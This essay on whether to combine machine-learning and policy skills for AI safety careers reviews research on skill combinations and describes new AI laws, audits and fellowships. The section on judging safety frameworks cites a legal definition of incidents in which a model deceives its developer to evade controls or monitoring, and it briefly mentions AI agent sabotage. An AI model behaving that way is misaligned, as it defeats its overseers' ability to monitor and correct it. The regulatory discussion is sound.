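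Employers should find it easier to judge people who already work for them. In *Building Careers in Project-Based Organizations*, De Stefano and Bidwell (2026) studied staff at a large American services firm that organised its work into projects. Employees with more varied projects in the latest year were less likely to be promoted, while those with more varied projects in earlier years rose faster. De Stefano and Bidwell suggest that recent variety is often a sign that someone hasn't found work that suits them. But familiarity doesn't always prevent typecasting. In *Typecasting and Generalism in Firm and Market*, Zuckerman (2005) found that typecasting restricted actors about as much when Hollywood studios employed them directly as it did later in the open market.

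The engineer considering a policy fellowship has five years of evidence of engineering skill and almost none of policy skill. They could write a short analysis of whether the testing requirements in a draft law would work in practice. An official could judge the writing by reading it and ask a technical colleague to check the technical claims.

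## What studies of wages and research show about combining skills

The engineer's short analysis could lead them to stay in engineering and bring some knowledge of policy to it, write papers that draw on both machine learning and law, or leave engineering for a policy job. Career advisers often call all three "combining skills", but researchers have mostly studied them separately, and the results differ. People with two complementary skills tend to earn more than people with one. Papers that join two fields can do very well, but scientists who write them publish less. Researchers who move to a distant field usually produce less influential work there, at least at first.

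80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* illustrates the difference between adding a skill and changing field. A construction worker who becomes an electrician and then specialises in data centres stays in construction, and each new skill makes the earlier experience more useful. Retraining as a data-centre accountant would mean leaving most of that experience behind. 80,000 Hours points out that electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average. But that figure compares places, so it doesn't measure how much the specialism itself is worth.

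### Mathematical and social skill

Jobs that need both mathematical and social skill have done well in the American labour market. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) used a government survey of what jobs involve to sort occupations as above or below the median for each skill. Between 1980 and 2012, occupations high in both grew by 7.2 percentage points as a share of the workforce, and their median hourly pay rose by about 26% after inflation. Occupations high in mathematics but low in social skill, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points, and their pay rose by only 5.9%.

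This doesn't show that employers wanted the combination itself. Occupations high in social skill but low in mathematics also grew, by 4.6 points, so employers may have wanted social skill with or without mathematics. The figures also describe jobs, and a person who acquires both skills won't necessarily get one of those jobs.

Deming therefore also looked at individuals, using a survey that has followed about 11,000 Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 22. A military entrance test measured their cognitive skill. For social skill, Deming combined how outgoing they said they were, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many high school clubs they joined and whether they played high school sports. The estimates imply the following wages for people one standard deviation above average, roughly the top sixth.

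| Above average in | Hourly wage compared with someone average in both |
|---|---|
| Cognitive skill only | 23% higher |
| Social skill only | 5% higher |
| Both, if the combination added nothing extra | 29% higher |
| Both, as estimated | 32% higher |

Most of the wage advantage comes from the two skills separately. The combination adds about another 2%. When Deming accounts for years of education, this falls to about 1% and is only weakly significant. When he compares this generation with a later one, using only workers aged 25 to 33, this extra gain disappears. He attributes this to the younger sample and to a cruder measure of social skill, since the later survey didn't ask about clubs or sports. He also finds no sign that social skill pays more in occupations that use a lot of mathematics.

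Social skill itself has become more valuable. Among full-time workers aged 25 to 33, a one-standard-deviation increase in social skill was associated with 2.0% higher pay in the earlier generation and 3.7% in the later one, while the figure for cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1%. However, Deming does not address whether adults can learn social skill, and being sociable as a teenager is quite different from having a second profession.

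Deming's explanation for the rising value of social skill also fits poorly with using his results to argue for learning a second profession. In his model, social skill makes it easier to coordinate, so workers can each do what they are best at and trade tasks with colleagues. If that is right, an engineer who gets on well with lawyers benefits by leaving the legal work to them instead of training as a lawyer.

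### Complementary skills in online work

Online freelancing sites provide more direct evidence on combinations because they list the skills each worker offers or each project needs. In *Skill networks and measures of complex human capital* (2017), Katharine Anderson uses one such site to draw a network linking skills that people use together. She reports that workers with diverse skills earned more than those with more specialised ones. She also distinguishes diverse workers whose skills are useful in many separate jobs, so they can take whatever work comes up, from those who can use their skills together on the same job. According to *New tool can help job searchers better position themselves in market* (2017), a news report on the study, the highest wages probably go to workers who use diverse skills together to fill a gap in the market.

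That is close to Wentworth's argument about rare combinations, but the evidence comes from one website, and Anderson observed people who already had their skills. A freelancer with an unusual, well-paid combination may also be better at each skill than other freelancers.

In *What is the price of a skill?*, Stephany and Teutloff (2024) estimated how much more a freelance project paid per hour if it needed a particular skill. They covered 962 skills, using 49,884 projects that 25,170 American freelancers completed between 2014 and 2022 on a site that asked not to be named. The estimates allow for the year, the type of work and the number of projects the freelancer had already done. On average, skills related to AI raised pay by 21%.

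Stephany and Teutloff then asked what makes a skill valuable. Supply and demand alone explained about 5% of the variation in value between skills. Adding the broad type of skill raised this to 10%, and adding the number, variety and value of the skills used alongside it raised it to 46%. When the three skills most closely linked to a skill were worth 10 percentage points more, that skill was worth about 7.6 points more. To avoid counting the same high wage twice, Stephany and Teutloff calculated the value of the linked skills from projects that didn't use the skill in question.

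Their estimate implies that a 1% increase in the number of workers offering a skill lowers its value by about 0.27 percentage points. The last working-paper version says 27 points, which is wrong because the number of workers enters the model as a logarithm.

For career advice, Stephany and Teutloff's most important conclusion is that most skills are worth more alongside skills of a different type. *What is the Price of a Skill?* (Stephany, Teutloff and Lehdonvirta, 2022), an earlier version using the same number of projects, concluded that most skills are worth more alongside skills of the *same* type. The main exception was software, which was over three times as valuable to administrative workers as to software workers. The earlier version simply compared average pay on projects that did and didn't need a skill. The later one is the better guide because it allowed for differences in experience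 and type of work. But the finding is not a strong basis for choosing what to learn, because it reversed when the method changed.

Stephany (2020) gives some independent support, using the profiles of 14,790 freelancers with 3,480 skills between them. Diverse skill sets tended to pay well there too, as did popular programming languages.

These findings come from work very different from most AI safety jobs. In Stephany and Teutloff's data, 85% of projects lasted a week or less, and every freelancer worked alone. Working alone favors people with several skills, because they have no colleague to supply the ones they lack. The data also cover only completed projects, so they leave out the many people who register on such sites but never complete one, including anyone whose unusual combination of skills found no buyer.

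### Varied backgrounds

Lazear tested his theory that founders need balanced skills on about 5,000 alumni of Stanford's business school. The number of different roles a person had held was by far the best predictor of whether they had started a business. Founders had also spread their courses at Stanford more evenly across subjects. Most founders took those courses before starting a business, so running one can't have caused the variety in their courses. But students who already planned to start a business may have chosen broad courses for that reason, and people who get bored easily may both change roles and leave their employers.

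The alumni study is about who becomes a founder, and provides little evidence on whether variety makes founders more successful. It is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to start an AI safety organisation than to someone who wants to work at one.

In *The Specialist Discount* (2016), Jennifer Merluzzi and Damon Phillips followed about 400 students who graduated from top American MBA programmes in 2008 and 2009, many of whom went into investment banking. A consistent specialist might have worked in banking before the degree, concentrated on finance during it and spent the summer at a bank. These students were less likely to receive more than one job offer than students who had, for example, come from advertising and added finance later. The specialists were also offered smaller bonuses, in some cases $48,000 less.

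This seems to contradict the evidence from the film industry, where newcomers benefited from concentrating on one genre. The likely explanation is that a degree from a top business school already shows ability, so a bank learns little from another year of banking experience, and something different may stand out. An actor with one film has no such credential. An applicant with a doctorate from a well-known machine-learning group may be in the same position as the MBAs, while a self-taught programmer is more like the actor. But the study covers one industry during a financial crisis, when banks may have had unusual reasons for wanting people who could do other things.

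### Papers that draw on two fields

Studies of research usually look at what a paper cites rather than what its authors know. Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers for *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, published in 2013. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cite the two together with how often this would happen by chance. By this measure, a paper could be conventional overall and still contain a few very unusual pairings.

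About 9% of papers that were highly conventional but also had some unusual pairings were among the most cited 5% in their field and year. Papers with only one of these features reached that level 5 or 6% of the time, close to what chance would give, and papers with neither did so about 2% of the time. The best mix was therefore mostly ordinary work in an established area, with a little from somewhere unexpected. Screwtape's advice to learn a small amount of a second skill would produce roughly this mix.

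But this finding isn't evidence that one person should have both skills. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual pairings to otherwise familiar work, and some of those teams probably combined specialists from different fields. Citations also measure attention, and scientists may cite an unusual paper because it is useful in two fields, even if it is no better than other papers.

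*Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), by Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko, covers almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work spanned more distant disciplines published fewer papers, but their papers attracted more citations. Leahey and her coauthors suggest that learning another field and working with people trained differently slow scientists down, and that reviewers may also be harder to satisfy. Publishing less is a bigger concern for a researcher with one year to produce something that will get them a job than for one with a permanent post.

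The scientists all worked at centres connected with industry, where interdisciplinary work is normal and colleagues from other fields are easy to find. The drawback could be larger for someone working alone. But it could be smaller in AI safety, where people often share results in short informal posts without waiting for peer review.

Funding is a further obstacle. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua analysed 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian research programme over five years. They measured how far apart each proposal's fields were on a tree of disciplines, where two branches of biology are closer together than biology and law. The further apart the fields, the less likely the proposal was to be funded, even after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of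 institution.

The proposals may have been turned down because reviewers found the half outside their own field hard to judge, or because the proposals were worse. We can't tell which from the funding decisions, since nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved. The result may not apply to the foundations that pay for much AI safety work, because their grantmakers don't divide proposals between academic disciplines in the same way.

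### Generalists when a field speeds up

The best evidence on how breadth relates to the pace of a field comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields and were less advanced in others. Their government stopped them from publishing abroad and tightly restricted travel, but around 1989 their work suddenly became available. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

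Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this event to compare specialists and generalists. They followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000, who had each published at least four papers before the collapse. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. Generalists were the 10% of mathematicians with the most varied records. The subfields where Soviet work had been strongest sped up, and Teodoridis and colleagues compared them with the rest. The table shows how output changed after 1989, relative to the differences that already existed.

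| Comparison | Number of papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists against generalists, slower subfields | 8% lower | 22% lower |
| Specialists against generalists, faster subfields | About 26% higher | About 43% higher |
| Generalists in faster subfields against generalists in slower ones | 23% lower | 37% lower |
| Specialists in faster subfields against specialists in slower ones | 5% higher (may be chance) | 16% higher |

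Teodoridis and colleagues report an 83% gain for specialists in faster subfields, relative to the change in slower subfields. The 43% gain in the table comes from multiplying 0.78, the factor for slower subfields, by 1.83, which gives 1.43.

Their explanation is that specialists in a slow field gradually use up the promising combinations of what they know, which gives an advantage to someone who borrows from elsewhere. Specialists also get stuck in habits. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people several problems that could all be solved by the same laborious method, then some that also had a much easier solution. None of them found the easier solution, compared with over 60% of a group he had warned to be careful. When a field speeds up, they argue, it has plenty of new material, which specialists can absorb faster than generalists, who have to keep up with several fields at once.

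In faster subfields, specialists' number of collaborators rose by up to 46% relative to generalists', again compared with the change in slower subfields. This suggests that other mathematicians became more interested in working with specialists, which may explain part of the specialists' gain.

This design is much stronger than comparing people who happen to have different skills, because nobody chose their speciality expecting the Soviet Union to collapse. Soviet mathematicians also emigrated and competed for jobs, which could have distorted the results, but the same pattern appears in Japan, which has no documented immigration of this kind.

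The study's main weakness as a basis for career advice is that its generalists had little breadth. A mathematician with ten papers, split evenly between two subfields, would fall almost exactly at the cutoff, so the generalists were people who published in slightly more than two branches of pure mathematics. The study included no one who combined fields as different as machine learning and contract law.

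### Moving to a distant field

All the mathematicians in that study were already established in their subfields. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and others studied what happens when researchers move into new areas. For each new paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited in earlier work. A paper that cited the same journals in the same proportions had a pivot of zero, and one that cited entirely different journals scored one. They used a similar measure for patents.

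The further researchers pivoted from their earlier work, the less influential their new work was. About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5%, compared with about 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. This penalty appeared in almost every field of science and area of patenting, and it has grown over the past five decades. Papers with large pivots were also less likely to be published, so the full penalty is probably larger than the difference in citations between published papers.

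Researchers who change fields may differ from those who stay. Some leave because their work is going badly, and they might have done badly anywhere. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one, including the COVID-19 pandemic. People from many fields started working on the virus because it was suddenly important, and those who had moved furthest still tended to do worse.

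An anonymous reviewer of the working paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised its data and broad applicability but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer also raised alternative explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want, and questioned using journals as a proxy for fields. These concerns are reasonable. A researcher who moves may need several years to produce their best work, and the measure compares a new paper with the person's previous work, so it describes the early work after a move better than the rest of a career.

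The pivot penalty is compatible with Uzzi's finding that unusual combinations do well. A statistician who cites a little gerontology in a statistics paper makes an unusual pairing with only a small pivot. If the same statistician switches entirely to gerontology and cites what other gerontologists cite, the pivot is large but the combination of sources is ordinary. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots drew less on the established mixtures of knowledge that Uzzi's most successful papers relied on.

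In his survey, Deming compared the same people's pay before and after they moved into occupations that require more social skill. He reports that moving up 10 percentiles on this scale raised pay by 3.9% for someone with average social skill. But the scale in his table runs from 0 to 10, so the coefficient of 0.0039 implies a rise of about 0.4%, or about 0.9% for someone whose social skill is one standard deviation higher. People who were already good at what the new job required gained more from moving, but the gains were small.

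### Were they abler to begin with?

Most of these studies compare people who have two skills with people who have one. If people who learn a second skill tend to be more able to begin with, the comparison makes the skill look more valuable than it is. For example, suppose half of all freelancers are very able and earn $60 an hour, the other half are less able and earn $40, and a second skill adds nothing to anyone's pay. If 60% of the more able group and 20% of the less able group learn a second skill, freelancers with two skills earn $55 an hour on average and the rest earn about $47. The second skill appears to raise pay by 18%, close to the 21% that Stephany and Teutloff found for AI skills.

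In some studies, the apparent benefit of breadth or an additional skill shrinks or disappears after accounting for other differences between people. Before the Soviet collapse, generalist mathematicians were 1.6 times as likely as specialists to produce highly cited papers. Teodoridis and colleagues suspected that this was because productive people have more papers to spread across subfields. When they matched each generalist to a specialist with a similar publication record, the difference disappeared. In Deming's survey, people whose social skills were one standard deviation higher earned 10.7% more, but the difference fell to 5.5% after accounting for cognitive skill.

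Experience causes a similar problem. Dorn, Schoner and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles*, examined the skills that nearly 9 million American graduates listed and found that those with more experience listed more. Someone with many skills is therefore likely to be further into their career, and would usually earn more anyway. People also can't combine skills freely, because many have to be learned in order, as *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* describes. Algebra, for example, comes before calculus. Someone who combines two advanced skills has all the earlier ones as well, and a beginner who wants the same pay would have to learn those too.

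Olmo Silva tested Lazear's theory more directly in a 2007 article that followed the same Italian workers over time to see whether a jack-of-all-trades is born or made. People with varied experience were more likely to become entrepreneurs, as Lazear predicted, but gaining more of it didn't seem to make a given person more likely to become one. This suggests that varied experience partly reflected what people were already like.

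Selection can also make skill combinations look less valuable than they are, since some people learn a second skill because they are struggling with the first. It is hard to know which effect is larger in a particular dataset. But most of the evidence on selection comes from cases where the more capable people diversified, so I would treat the wage estimates as upper limits unless there is a specific reason not to.

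### Entering AI safety from another field

None of these studies includes AI safety workers, so applying the results to them takes some judgement. The pivot penalty is probably the most relevant result for a newcomer, who can consider how far a move would take them from their previous work. A machine-learning researcher who starts testing models for deception will use mostly the same methods and read many of the same papers. An economist who takes up interpretability has to learn a new subject, but would move a much shorter distance by studying how companies respond to AI regulation. Job titles can be misleading about this distance, because a security engineer who joins an AI safety organisation may change employer and cause while doing nearly the same work.

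Moving to a distant field can still be worthwhile despite a large penalty. Those who moved furthest were about 3.4 times less likely to write a highly cited paper than those who hardly moved (2.2% against 7.4%). If an equally successful piece of work does more than 3.4 times as much good in AI safety as in the old field, the move is better on average. Many people who move into AI safety believe the ratio is far higher. But the calculation is only valid if citations are a fair measure of success in both fields, and it leaves out the chance that the newcomer can't get a job at all.

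Because AI safety is changing quickly, the Soviet evidence seems to favour choosing one area of it and staying there, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the specialists who gained had already published in their subfield for years, which a newcomer has not. Second, the Soviet results added to what specialists knew, while a new generation of AI models can make some existing expertise obsolete. A researcher who has spent three years on a method that no longer works on current models may have less of a lead than a mathematician had in 1990.

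Newcomers to AI safety also have fewer experts to catch up with. If the field grows by 21 to 30% a year, as the 2025 count suggests, about half of its members arrived within the past three years, even if nobody left. The researchers Hill and colleagues studied often moved into fields where others had decades of experience. The penalty may therefore be smaller in the newest parts of AI safety, and closer to the usual size in parts that rely on an old discipline, such as cryptography or international law.

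For the engineer, adding policy knowledge to engineering work looks safer than leaving engineering for general policy work. They could help a government institute design tests for AI models, which would use their five years of engineering experience every day and require only some knowledge of how officials write rules. They could also write with a lawyer, since teams are good at producing the unusual combinations that Uzzi and colleagues found successful. A policy fellowship could lead to either technical or general policy work, so before accepting one the engineer should ask how many former fellows still use their technical skills in their jobs.

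## Machine learning with policy

Machine learning with policy is probably the best-known skill pairing in AI safety, and the engineer would acquire it through a policy fellowship. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours says there is a "huge need" for people who understand technologies such as AI and also have policy and communication skills. It suggests that they can act as a bridge between technical systems and their real-world use, and adds that anyone who can do machine learning has much more credibility in AI policy.

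The guide gives no count of unfilled jobs to support this. It relies on Deming's findings about social skill, but a sociable engineer may know nothing about how a bill becomes law. According to the guide, though, people in some fields, such as sales, succeed by being exceptional at one thing, and one impressive achievement usually leads to more opportunities than several moderate ones. An engineer who has built a widely used test for AI models may therefore have more success with officials by improving the test than by taking a course in public administration.

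Combining machine learning with policy is a good choice if few people have both skills, if somebody needs both, and if hiring two specialists would work less well. The last condition depends on what the work involves, so it helps to look at two tasks in detail.

### Turning a test result into a legal threshold

Some legislators want rules that depend on what a model can do. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal draft from June 2026 lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill would define. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a newer discussion draft, would let a federal agency require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Someone has to turn phrases like these into numerical thresholds for developers.

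Suppose a state wants stricter security for any model that could help an amateur break into company networks. With invented figures, the work might go like this:

1. An official decides which harm the rule should prevent and how much cost to developers is acceptable (policy).
2. A researcher builds a test that stands in for the harm, such as 100 practice networks for the model to attack (machine learning).
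3. They fix the conditions of the test. A model that breaks into a network on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The right number of attempts depends partly on how many a real attacker could make before someone noticed (both).
4. They choose a threshold and allow for chance. If the threshold is 20 networks out of 100, a model with a true success rate of 16% will reach it in about one test in six. With 400 networks and a threshold of 80, this falls to about 2%, but the test costs more. How many false alarms to accept is a political question (both).
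5. A lawyer writes down who runs the test, whether it comes before staff use the model or only before public release, and what happens after a high score (policy).
6. Someone defends the draft in negotiations. If a lobbyist suggests replacing "20 attempts" with "reasonable testing", the negotiator has to see at once that this could cut the reported figure from 64% to 5% (both).

Two specialists could divide up most of this. The last step is the hardest to share, because the negotiator may be in the room without the other specialist, and a bad compromise can sound harmless. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be even harder to write, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain results. If the two tests use separate sets of tasks, the typical error in that difference is about 40% larger than in either result.

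Drafting can also move quickly. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the discussion draft came out about two weeks later. An expert whom the sponsors' staff didn't already know would have had little time to influence the wording.

But the state laws passed so far don't require much of this work. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, originally used computing power to define a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this with annual revenue above $500 million, the same figure as in California's SB 53. Lawmakers may keep preferring thresholds like revenue, which an accountant can easily check. If they do, few people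 will be needed to turn capability tests into law.

### Judging a developer's safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have adequate safeguards for any model that gives attackers substantial help. An adviser helping a regulator check whether the developer is keeping that promise would use machine learning and policy skills at different points.

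| Step | Machine learning | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| List the requirements | Little needed | Read the law and separate firm promises from hopes |
| Make each promise checkable | Say which test results would amount to substantial help | Look for wording that lets the developer off |
| Examine the evidence | Check that testers gave the model good tools and enough attempts | Request missing documents within the regulator's powers |
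| Compare the promise with events | Work out whether an incident shows that safeguards failed | Decide whether the failure broke a commitment |
| Advise the head of the agency | Explain how certain the technical finding is | Recommend a response and predict the developer's reply |

Developers have a reason to make vague commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law holds companies to their own commitments but "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". A promise to use adequate safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to block 99% of one kind of request. A lawyer will notice that "adequate" is vague, but may not notice when a promise that looks precise is based on an easy test.

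Incident reports raise similar problems. The RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer can read the logs and say whether the model hid something. But whether an internal trial was designed to elicit deception depends partly on what its designers intended, and deciding whether the risk increased "materially" takes legal judgment as well as a technical estimate.

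Large developers will have to report such incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. They therefore also need people with both skills, or a lawyer and an engineer who can confer within that time, even on a weekend.

For a routine review of a framework, a lawyer and an engineer seem at least as good as one person with both skills. They can work in turn, meet briefly and spend the rest of their time on other reviews. Under those conditions, the pair came out ahead in the earlier arithmetic. One person with both skills has a larger advantage in negotiations and urgent incidents, where a pair may have no time to consult each other.

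### Demand from new laws

The new laws and bills differ in who would check the developers, and this affects which employers will need people.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | State agencies and the attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
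| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts (federal) | Proposed | Independent verification organisations |

In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The governor's November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, describes two additional laws that were recently signed. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. The press release also recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Each of these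 would need staff who can judge whether a developer's account is believable.

New York's office can write detailed rules as well as receive reports (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's attorney general has also created a unit to enforce AI laws, investigate harms and help develop policy (Fox-Sowell, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

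The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). That leaves very little time to find people who understand both the models and what an auditor has to prove.

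All this is good evidence that demand is rising, but the laws cover few companies. If ten developers each needed an audit team of eight, and three states each employed a dozen people, there would be 116 jobs, equal to about a tenth of the people working in AI safety in 2025. Many of those jobs would suit a lawyer or an engineer with only one of the two skills. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a few hundred newcomers with both skills could fill the field quite quickly.

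The federal jobs are also uncertain. Congress has passed none of the three bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so mid-2028 at the earliest. Opinion in Washington has changed fast and could change back while someone is still training for the work. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted in June that, less than three months earlier, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI.

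### Fellowships and government employers

Fellowships are the usual way for technical people to enter government in the United States. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. The Horizon Fellowship helps people move into technology policy, and 80,000 Hours thinks experienced people can often apply after several months of reading and networking, without another degree. Fellowships typically last one or two years, and some are for experienced professionals and others for recent graduates.

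According to Friedrich (2026), in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, the California Council on Science and Technology has placed more than 200 scientists with doctorates in state government over 17 years. That is about 12 a year across all the sciences. In June 2026, the council's new residency for more senior experts placed its first two AI advisers, Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services and Justin Norman at the Department of Technology.

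Chen's job is close to the second task above. He advises the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, focusing on safety incidents, cyber defence and the risks of AI that developers use internally. Earlier, he researched how language models can learn human preferences at Berkeley, then worked at METR, where he advised developers on their safety frameworks and helped review one company's report on sabotage by AI agents. He seems to have learned policy largely through technical work that governments needed, rather than by leaving machine learning and starting again.

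The council's chief executive thanked the "many outstanding candidates" for these two posts. Press releases often say this, but if it is true, many people want to combine the skills, and the field is short of either posts or people with several years' experience of both. 80,000 Hours says that few people in AI governance have more than a couple of years' experience. The combination is therefore probably still rare among senior people, but competition for entry-level places may already be strong.

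Government AI institutes offer another route. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has run the federal government's voluntary testing of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would give it far more power, including the power to limit the growth of AI capabilities. The guide describes Britain's AI Security Institute as rapidly growing and well respected in its field. Someone who tests models at either institute uses technical skills every day and can learn how officials use the results. For a machine-learning engineer, this is a much smaller career change than becoming a legislative aide.

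The main cost is lower pay. 80,000 Hours says that machine-learning skill "commands huge salaries", which governments rarely match. As a hypothetical example, if the engineer could earn $300,000 a year in industry and $130,000 in government, two years in government would cost $340,000 before tax. This would matter less to someone who already had enough savings to live on for a long time than to someone who hoped to build up savings before starting a risky project.

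High pay may also draw experienced people out of public-interest work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, had 18 writers and advisers. According to its notes, six had changed jobs by publication. Only Chen went to a government agency. Two joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and one went to a research institute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, joined OpenAI. Six moves are too few to prove much, and there may have been many reasons for each. But both AI companies already had plenty of engineers, and here they hired people with experience of law and politics.

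### Can agencies manage without the combination?

An agency can often rely on other people for technical expertise, and an official who can consult them has less need to understand the models in detail. California's November recommendations drew on four outside experts: a former technology executive who had been the White House's first chief digital officer, a professor who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation, a former acting director of the White House science office, and a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. New York is setting up a separate centre whose researchers will study whether AI systems are secure or open to manipulation, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

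Borrowing experts works best when the agency already knows what to ask. If nobody on staff can tell a demanding test from an easy one, the agency may not realise that it needs help, or may hire a bad auditor. Lazear's founders have the same problem when they hire specialists. Borrowed experts may also have conflicts of interest. *Trust but Verify* observes that the AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so many of the best-informed outsiders will have worked for a company under review or hope to do so. These are good reasons for an agency to employ at least one technically skilled person, though they don't show that every policy analyst should learn to train models.

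Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly once someone leaves the laboratory. *Trust but Verify* describes how, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding, and models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. An engineer who had moved to a legislature at the start of that year and stopped following the research would have given poor advice by the end of it.

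Some of the engineer's knowledge, such as how running 20 attempts instead of one affects a test's results, stays useful as models change, and so does the habit of asking what a test leaves out. But knowledge of which safeguards currently work, or how much help a model gives to attackers, might be out of date within months. An adviser can slow this by spending a day a week running tests or by returning to technical work between government posts. People at testing institutes have less of this problem because working with new models is part of their job, which is another reason for the engineer to prefer a government institute to general policy work.

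The most serious objection is that political skill may be scarcer than machine learning skill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments dealt with this mainly by bringing the law closer to California's, and that work required drafting and negotiation more than knowledge of how models work.

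The first full-time hire at New York's new oversight office supports the same conclusion. Marc Gilman, its deputy director, is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and used to be head of compliance at an AI security company. He combines law with experience of the technology industry, but there is no sign that he has trained models. Later hires may well be more technical, but the state chose to start with someone who knew how to run a regulatory programme.

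Political standing is hard to acquire and easy to damage. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some independent AI evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism. Contacts in that movement may help someone get a job at an evaluator but make it harder for officials to trust the results. Similarly, the guide warns that working for a politician will associate a person with a single party. An engineer who wants to advise governments for many years should therefore consider where they learn policy as well as how well they learn it.

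Technical skill is still useful in policy, but engineers shouldn't assume that a few months of reading will teach them the policy side. An official who knows how to get a bill through a committee and spends three months learning how AI models are tested may be more useful than an engineer who spends the same time learning about committees. The engineer's advantage is greatest in work where a technical mistake would be serious and hard for others to spot, such as writing test conditions, investigating incidents or supervising auditors.

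### Success stories

Published accounts of people who entered policy are encouraging. Rashida Polk was a nurse for eight years before joining the Horizon Fellowship. In under two years she was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19 and on oversight of high-risk virus research. A woman the guide calls Elena slept on a friend's couch in Washington, met every contact she could, got an internship through one of those meetings, and at 21 was working on pandemic prevention at the White House. Jeffrey Ding translated Chinese articles about AI for a newsletter that reached 17,000 subscribers, and later became a professor and testified to the Senate.

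These stories show that fast moves are possible, and they contain useful tactics, such as producing something officials can read before being hired, as Ding did. But 80,000 Hours chose them to illustrate its advice, and it calls Elena's case "extreme". They also offer little evidence about combining machine learning with policy, because Polk's earlier expertise was in nursing, Elena worked on pandemics, and Ding stood out for his knowledge of China.

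A fair count would include everyone who began a fellowship in a given year, even those who left early, and cover what they were doing one, three and five years later. It would also cover whether they still used their technical skills, since a former engineer who now arranges meetings for a senator is not evidence for the value of combining machine learning with policy. A comparison group is needed too, because people who win competitive fellowships might have entered government anyway. The best available group is probably the applicants who narrowly missed a place.

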